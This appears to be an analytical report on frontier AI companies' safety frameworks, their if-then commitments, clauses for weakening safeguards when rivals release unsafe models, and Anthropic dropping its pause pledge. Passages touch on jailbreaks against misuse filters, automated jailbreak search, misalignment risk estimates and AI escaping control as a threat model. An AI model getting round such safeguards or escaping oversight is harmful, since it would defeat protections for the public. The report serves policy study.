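# How frontier AI safety frameworks hold up against events they did not plan for

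## What safety frameworks promise and how to test them against outside events

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as a pandemic started with an engineered pathogen or an AI system escaping human control. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met. The condition is usually that a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards include filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

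METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers, had neither signed the agreement nor published a framework. Companies with frameworks therefore compete partly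 with developers that have none.

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's ninth version, numbered 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has also added a separate document for its duties under Californian and European law, though OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on a further framework, for safety documentation during training.

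### How an if-then commitment works

Help with biological weapons is a good example to follow through the steps because most of the twelve companies cover it. The first step is a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to catastrophe. In the usual account, a person or small group wants to cause mass death but lacks the training to make and spread a pathogen, and an AI model supplies the missing expertise. Some companies describe this in more detail than others. In passages that METR quotes, Meta distinguishes small cells of low or moderate skill, who manage difficult laboratory work with the model's help, from well-resourced experts who use it to make an existing agent more dangerous.

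The company then sets the point at which a model's ability is dangerous enough to act on. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. OpenAI also has two levels. High covers models that could help novices create known threats, and Critical covers models that could help experts develop new ones or carry out the whole process without human help. For the High level, OpenAI compares the model's help with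 the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model does not change the baseline.

Such definitions leave a lot to judgment. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complains that the High threshold could refer to a model that helps 0.01% of novices or one that helps all of them, though these are different dangers.

Evaluations test how close a model is to a capability threshold. In an uplift trial, novices attempt relevant tasks with access to the model, and researchers judge how much it helped them. According to METR, Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and answer a public set of biology questions. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, because a determined attacker would. This is easy to get wrong, and Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that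 in the first year some of its tests left out basic techniques for doing it, and that it finished one round of testing three days late. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

Test results alone rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, saying they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and began to require a reasoned argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. OpenAI also acted before a model had clearly crossed a threshold. It later recalled that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, when it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and more security.

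A model at the threshold then needs safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for four layers of them. Access controls decide who may use the model and under which restrictions. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that act as filters, read requests and answers and can stop an answer midway. Slower monitoring then examines the exchanges more closely. The last layer looks for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around the filters, and patches them. Anthropic now pledges to keep protections at least as robust as the ones it first built on this pattern. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company reached a related goal of having an automated method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined.

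A safety framework may include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or release until the required safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic (2026) gave up its unilateral pause commitment in the rewrite of its framework it announced in February.

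At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether these measures are sufficient. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the trust must approve it themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, but executives make the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the executives and can review their decisions, which the board may reverse.

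The last step is publication. Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report every three to six months and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. It requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models that could automate AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the company's revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

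In September 2026, OpenAI followed the same process in a different field, cybersecurity. It had warned that its Astra model might reach the Critical level, and after more tests it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the finding obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards. The trigger was a result from OpenAI's own evaluations, which is the kind that if-then commitments are designed for.

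### How firm the promises are

At SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure what the twelve frameworks commit companies to. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the company did not mention to 100% for the highest standard. Phrases like "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

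Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but they are measured against a standard that older industries took decades to reach and that the researchers call aspirational. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall concerns measures that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

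The most important finding for outside events is that companies keep discretion over the key decisions. Most qualify their commitments to pause with phrases such as "as appropriate", and executives usually have final authority. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Many also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now. None sets a firm number for how well its misuse filters must work, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Several measure risk against what competitors do, so one company's lower standard can give others a reason to lower theirs.

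Few companies track changes in risk that come from outside their own models, such as more capable attackers or cheaper ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this measure, while Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%. No company scored above 10% on open-ended testing to discover unknown kinds of risk. NVIDIA is a partial exception to the overall pattern because it promises regular safety drills that stress-test its emergency plans.

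Anthropic defends looser wording, saying it found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe what a developer should be able to show. Stelling and colleagues grant that flexibility may suit a young field if the purpose of a framework is to help a company learn. Flexibility works less well if the purpose is to let outsiders hold the company to its commitments, and laws in California and the European Union now give frameworks that purpose too.

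The scores have limits too. The researchers graded documents, not conduct, so a careful company with a thin framework does badly. They gave credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to be useful. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's grade applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not to the current version. Other raters, who consider more than the text, rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Meta 5%. The scores are best read as a measure of how well an outsider could predict or check a company's decisions from its framework. The evidence on that narrower point is fairly strong, since the researchers published their reasons for every score.

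### Events from outside

An outside event changes the conditions in which a framework operates but does not result from the company's own model tests. Examples include a rival's release, a theft of weights, a government order, a new law, pressure from investors and the departure of safety staff. A thief can run a stolen model on computers that lack the developer's filters. Resignations can leave the company without the people who conduct its evaluations. Neither event makes the model more capable, so a commitment that depends on a capability threshold does not require the company to do anything new.

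The frameworks already cover some outside events. Anthropic's has an appendix on competitors, with one commitment that applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead and another that applies if all its closest rivals have strong safety measures. Companies could have planned for other events but did not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure that the policy has enough resources, but the policy sets out no procedure for a sudden loss of the staff who build and test the safeguards, although people often leave companies. Companies could not have written clauses for events that nobody foresaw, so they have to fall back on their general rules about who decides.

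Hindsight makes it hard to tell an oversight from a surprise, because almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened. One fair check is whether anyone had described the event in print beforehand. A scenario exercise is a written or played-out sequence of events that people use to find where a plan fails. The outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out rather than the details of the plan.

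An outside event can also change how a company measures risk. Absolute risk is the total chance of severe harm from a company's models, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk a company's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. A rival's reckless release can therefore reduce a company's marginal risk while making the world more dangerous.

Five questions allow a comparison between one event and another:

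1. Did the company name the event in its framework? If it did not, the next thing to ask is whether it could have.
2. Did it write down what would follow? A clause that mentions an event and leaves the response open gives outsiders little to check.
3. Who decides, and whom must they tell? A decision that executives can take alone, and disclose months later, differs from one that needs the board's approval and a public notice.
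4. Did the response raise safeguards or lower them? Suppose a rival's model already helps novices with biological weapons. A company might strengthen its own filters, or it might conclude that they no longer prevent much.
5. What happened? Conduct can depart from the text in either direction. xAI, as Stelling and colleagues point out, had committed itself to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

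## A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards

When a developer releases a dangerous model with no filters, anyone a more careful company turns away can use it instead. Some frameworks address this with an adjustment clause, which lets a company change its requirements because a rival has released a risky model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most detailed adjustment clause from before 2026.

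### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system at the High or Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The developer must also have done so without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed itself to. A capable model with good filters does not count, and neither does a weak model with none. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

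1. It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It finds that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

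OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system" as the trigger, while the full text also covers systems in development. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot check a claim about one that a competitor keeps in-house.

OpenAI gave no number for a "meaningful" increase in risk and set no deadline for the public acknowledgment. It does not need anyone outside the company to agree that the conditions hold, and it has no rule for restoring the old safeguards if the rival later adds its own. The clause has no decision procedure of its own, so presumably OpenAI's usual one applies.

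The condition about staying more protective still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 25% and still meet the condition. If the rival had published its model's weights, almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would be more protective. In these cases, the only real limit is the condition about overall risk.

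A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI does not specify whether a higher baseline should count for or against stronger safeguards. If it counts against them, a rival's release could lower the standard in an ordinary decision without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment.

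This text still appears to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework and described an approach that would extend beyond it. Two weeks later, when OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document for Californian and European law, has no clause about rivals' releases and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI would therefore still have to justify the release under that document, even if it made an adjustment under the Preparedness Framework.

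### What other companies wrote

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 built the comparison with rivals into its capability threshold. A model reached the critical level, at which Meta would stop development, if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the company had identified. If a competitor's model already made the scenario possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. A rival's release could therefore move a Meta model from above the threshold to below it, and Meta would have no adjustment to announce.

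OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, but it handled this point differently. One criterion is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools other than frontier AI. OpenAI's thresholds also use fixed baselines, such as the tools of 2021 for biological weapons and its researchers' productivity in 2024 for self-improvement. A rival's release can therefore change how much protection OpenAI requires, but not whether OpenAI has to call its own model dangerous.

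In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if other developers did too. It argued that the safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant companies used them. In its framework from the same month, Microsoft measures the capability a model adds beyond tools that are already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.

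Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 revision relaxed this condition. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's required the company to seek regulation but did not require it to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic replaced this passage in 2026 with longer commitments about competitors.

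All these provisions are based on marginal risk, but OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to say so publicly if they relied on theirs, whereas Meta could apply its test without a public statement.

### When several companies reason the same way

Individually small steps can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies have equally capable models. With full safeguards, each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 0.5 points. If one company then drops its safeguards and its model adds 2 points instead, the total rises to 2.4 points.

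Each of the other four considers a cheaper set of safeguards that would raise its own share from 0.1 to 0.4 points. Each takes the current state of the world as its baseline, decides that an increase of 0.3 points is not meaningful, and adopts the cheaper safeguards.

| Step | Total yearly risk | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| All five use full safeguards | 0.5% | – |
| One company drops its safeguards | 2.4% | 380% |
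| A second company loosens | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| A third loosens | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| A fourth loosens | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| The fifth loosens | 3.6% | 9.1% |

Together the four adjustments raise the risk by 1.2 points, a 50% increase from its level after the reckless release. No single company causes more than a quarter of that rise. Each step also looks smaller than the one before it, because every company that loosens its safeguards raises the baseline for the next. The last company can therefore justify loosening its safeguards most easily, even though the risk is highest by then.

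The companies' arithmetic is correct. If the fifth company had kept its full safeguards, the total risk would have been 3.3% instead of 3.6%, so its restraint would have prevented only a twelfth of the risk. The problem is that each company decides alone and treats the others' choices as fixed.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each looser model adds new danger. Attackers may all use the model with no safeguards. In that case, the other four companies might each add only 0.02 points by loosening their safeguards, or 0.08 in total, and the clause would do little harm. Most attackers would probably choose the unprotected model if it is free, easy to run and as good as the others. Fewer would choose it if it needs expensive hardware or if the better-protected models are more capable. A company that wants to use an adjustment clause therefore needs evidence about which models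 attackers would use, as well as what the rival's model can do.

### The dispute over the clause

The case for the clause starts from the fact that safeguards use computing power and can hinder legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also warned that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If attackers already have an unrestricted model of the same strength, strict filters on the better-protected one may mainly hold back defenders. This argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because few people have a defensive need for instructions on making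 a pathogen.

Another argument for such a clause is that a company under pressure may weaken its safeguards whatever its framework requires, and the clause lets it do so openly. AI Lab Watch, which is otherwise harsh about OpenAI's framework, calls the section on marginal risk good because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, and because a public promise to share evidence is better than none. But AI Lab Watch does not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rivals, and doubts that the framework is strong enough to constrain the company at all.

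Opponents of such clauses worry about a downward ratchet like the one in the table, where standards fall easily and do not rise again. OpenAI anticipated this, and promises to keep its standards above the rival's in order to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". But every company can keep that promise by staying slightly above the worst developer, so total risk can still rise. The condition about overall risk could prevent this if OpenAI measured the increase from before any company had loosened its safeguards. OpenAI does not specify a baseline, and the natural reading is that it means the world after the rival's release. Requiring each company to count the adjustments others have already made would fix much of this problem.

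Another objection is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's release meets the trigger, and the executives making that decision benefit commercially if the answer is yes. They may know little about a closed competitor's safeguards, and OpenAI does not explain what "rigorously confirm" involves. However, OpenAI has promised to make its decision public, so outsiders can challenge it. This works fairly well if the rival has published its weights, since independent testers can then repeat the measurements, but badly for an unreleased model, where the evidence might be intelligence or rumor that OpenAI could not share.

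The clause is meant for exceptional circumstances that may become normal. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects that advanced hacking ability will soon spread beyond a few leading American companies as techniques spread and competitors catch up. Supporters can take this as a reason to have a clause ready. But if the forecast is right, some developer will nearly always have a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, so the condition that triggers the clause could usually be met. The strength of OpenAI's safeguards would then depend almost entirely on how strictly it interprets "meaningfully".

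No company appears to have publicly invoked a clause of this kind. OpenAI had an obvious opportunity in September 2026, when it released Astra into a market with many capable competitors, but it justified the release by pointing to its own safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it also monitored all outside use of the model that involved tools, which took significant computing power. So far, OpenAI has publicly used its framework to add protections in response to its own tests, rather than to remove them in response to a rival. This is limited evidence of restraint, because rivals' models could have influenced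 which safeguards OpenAI judged sufficient without OpenAI announcing it.

### DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the best models available, and anyone could download and modify it. Its safeguards were poor. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak method to try 50 harmful requests from a standard test set, and R1 blocked none of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that R1 had done worse than any other model the company had tested for giving out hard-to-find information relevant to biological weapons. He added that such models were not yet dangerous in this respect.

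OpenAI published its adjustment clause three months later. It gave the "growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as one reason for revising the framework, without naming DeepSeek.

R1 would almost certainly not have met the trigger. In the same revision, OpenAI says that even its own most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model on a par with o1 would also have been below the High level. R1 lacked comparable safeguards but was not dangerously capable, and OpenAI had no High-level safeguards to lower in response. The case supports OpenAI's decision to require both dangerous capability and weak safeguards. A clause that depended on weak safeguards alone would have applied to R1 at once and given companies an early excuse to lower their own.

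Anthropic and OpenAI both moved toward stronger safeguards in the following months. Anthropic added protections against chemical and biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in July OpenAI began to treat a model as High capability in biology. Both acted because they could no longer rule out that their own models were dangerous. R1 remained freely available throughout, and neither company publicly treated it as a reason for weaker safeguards.

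### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, is a harder test. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company introduced the model on October 24, 2026, and announced at the same time that it had reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks. Moonshot is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR listed, but it did something resembling an if-then commitment when it measured a dangerous ability and acted on the result before publishing the weights.

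According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from its model's training data and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company wanted to weaken the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws while keeping its general programming skill. In an internal test of this hacking ability, the model scored 81%, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the previous model scored 33%.

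The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of what would have been a 57.5-point rise over the previous model's score. This may be partly because finding flaws draws on the same skills as writing good code. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also notes that the model appears to share its base with the previous one and to differ mainly in later training. If so, Moonshot could keep new hacking material out but could not easily remove what the base had already learned. Maier cautions that the launch post was not a technical report and that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until the company released the weights, which it had promised to do by November 4.

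Whether K3.1 Pro meets OpenAI's trigger depends first on its ability. For cybersecurity, the High level includes automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on a test of finding and exploiting flaws suggests that it may have reached that level, though success in a controlled setting does not prove success against real, defended systems. The score may also understate the danger, because someone with enough computing power could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen material, to try to teach it what Moonshot left out. OpenAI's own framework suggests that testers should fine-tune a model if its weights will become public, because attackers can do the same.

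Whether the safeguards are comparable is harder to judge. OpenAI relies largely on measures that work only while a model runs on servers it controls, such as classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of these. Moonshot did filter the training data, which is one of the few protections that remain after a download. OpenAI could fairly argue that this is not comparable to its own protections. But it would be wrong to describe K3.1 Pro as a model without safeguards, and OpenAI's clause does not explain how to compare a model that lacks certain knowledge with one that has it but runs behind filters.

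If OpenAI decided that the trigger was met, it could test the weights itself once they were public and announce its finding. Its server-side filters would easily make it more protective than Moonshot. Overall risk would again be the only serious obstacle. For an older OpenAI model about as strong as K3.1 Pro, the company could argue that looser filters would add little risk. It could not reasonably say this of Astra, which it places a level higher, because an attacker with K3.1 Pro would still lack Astra's additional capabilities. The clause covers adjustments "in that capability area" and does not expressly require the rival's model to be as dangerous as the one whose safeguards OpenAI wants to lower. Whether that requirement applies in practice would depend on how strictly OpenAI assesses overall risk.

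Moonshot also reasons in terms of marginal risk. InternetUA quotes the company as aiming not to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. Under such a rule, Moonshot has to stay behind the most capable model. If the limit includes closed models, each advance by OpenAI or Anthropic raises the level that Moonshot may publish, even though those companies keep their models behind filters and Moonshot cannot do so with open weights. If OpenAI then treated Moonshot's release as grounds for an adjustment, each company would be using the other's conduct to justify its own, and neither rule would set an upper limit on the total risk.

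Moonshot may have had other reasons for caution besides its stated aim. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Moonshot also argues that open weights help security because more organizations can use them to check their own software. That benefit is real, but it comes from the same ability that the company tried to reduce, so each further reduction would also make the model less useful to defenders.

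## Competitors keep going and Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety framework, which was to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that competitors would keep going if it stopped, and that the world might then be worse off. No single release prompted the change, so Anthropic had time to decide how it would respond to a capable rival with weak safeguards. It now promises to explain its actions in that case, but not to pause.

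### What the 2023 policy promised

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the 2023 policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels. The promise concerned absolute risk, so it did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and each capability threshold required a certain level. It defined ASL-3, which it adopted with Claude Opus 4, in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it found safeguards for models several generations away hard to specify. It hoped to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do.

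The emergency clause that Anthropic broadened in 2024 allowed exceptions to the promise. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the AI policy institute GovAI, that this clause was in a footnote and made every commitment conditional in principle. Many readers still thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he also recalls helping METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He says the main aim was to make companies build safeguards urgently, because falling short of their own published standards would embarrass them.

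The policy achieved this at least once. To meet the ASL-3 standard for resisting jailbreaks, Anthropic had to build filters into its production systems, keep them cheap to run, handle customers' complaints and requests for exemptions, and get partners who serve its models to run the same filters. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not resist jailbreaks as well as they do now without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

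### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. The two nearly match at the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects them to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry.

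The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself widens at higher thresholds. For novel weapons, it recommends safeguards that hold against well-funded attackers, which would probably mean about level 4 on the security scale from the research organization RAND. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against states stealing model weights. Anthropic itself plans only to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, study the most worrying threats and share its findings with policymakers. For models that could automate AI research, it lists several security and monitoring projects but says it cannot guarantee safety on its own.

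Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its own work. It calls them "not hard commitments", but it grades its progress in public and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. One goal was the automated search for jailbreaks, which Anthropic completed in October 2026, ahead of its January 1, 2027 deadline. It had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Another goal concerns regulation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

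Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, compares its protections with its recommendations for the industry, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's August 2026 report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release.

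The same report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The strict promise to pause was still in force for most of that time, but it did not prevent the lapse. The new kind of report made the lapse public, although only after it had ended.

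### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic presents this as a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without any, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence the field. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough that the company wants to prepare.

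Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the argument more bluntly, telling TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a passage reproduced in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but a spokeswoman told TIME that this was unrelated to the dropped pledge, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026).

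A pause would remove the risk that Anthropic's next models add, and it might slow rivals who no longer had to keep up with them. It would also reduce Anthropic's research and influence, and the argument against pausing holds only if that loss outweighs the benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices, and that a company can exert some of this pull without leading, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes up that admission and argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race toward superintelligence in exchange for safety practices he considers badly inadequate. Anthropic's policy does not estimate the benefits or the losses of a pause, so its central premise is plausible but untested.

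Its other reasons rest on more experience. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies ended.

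Karnofsky thinks this uncertainty is the main reason a pause would fail to warn others. Anthropic would have to stop when it could no longer show that a model was safe, perhaps years before it could convince anyone else that the model was dangerous. He expects that in the present political climate the company would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company is more credible when it calls for a general slowdown while it is winning.

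Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes nearly the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. His argument depends on the American lead over China, so he seems to have a national pause in mind. It does not show that one company could achieve the same by stopping alone.

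The requirements were another obstacle. Readers generally understood the next safety levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. RAND describes its highest security level, meant for the most capable of those attackers, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to achieve such protection in time were a pause, potentially of years, or security so restrictive that it would have much the same effect.

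Karnofsky also describes how this affected risk assessment inside the company. If staff had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic's rules would have forced it to slow down or stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Karnofsky has an obvious interest in defending a rewrite that he led, but this is an awkward thing for an Anthropic employee to admit. It points to a flaw in any if-then commitment with severe consequences for the company that makes it, because the same company judges whether the condition is met.

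### The commitments about competitors

Version 3.0 included an appendix on competitors, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps it almost unchanged. The two commitments that can force a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research.

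| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
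| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

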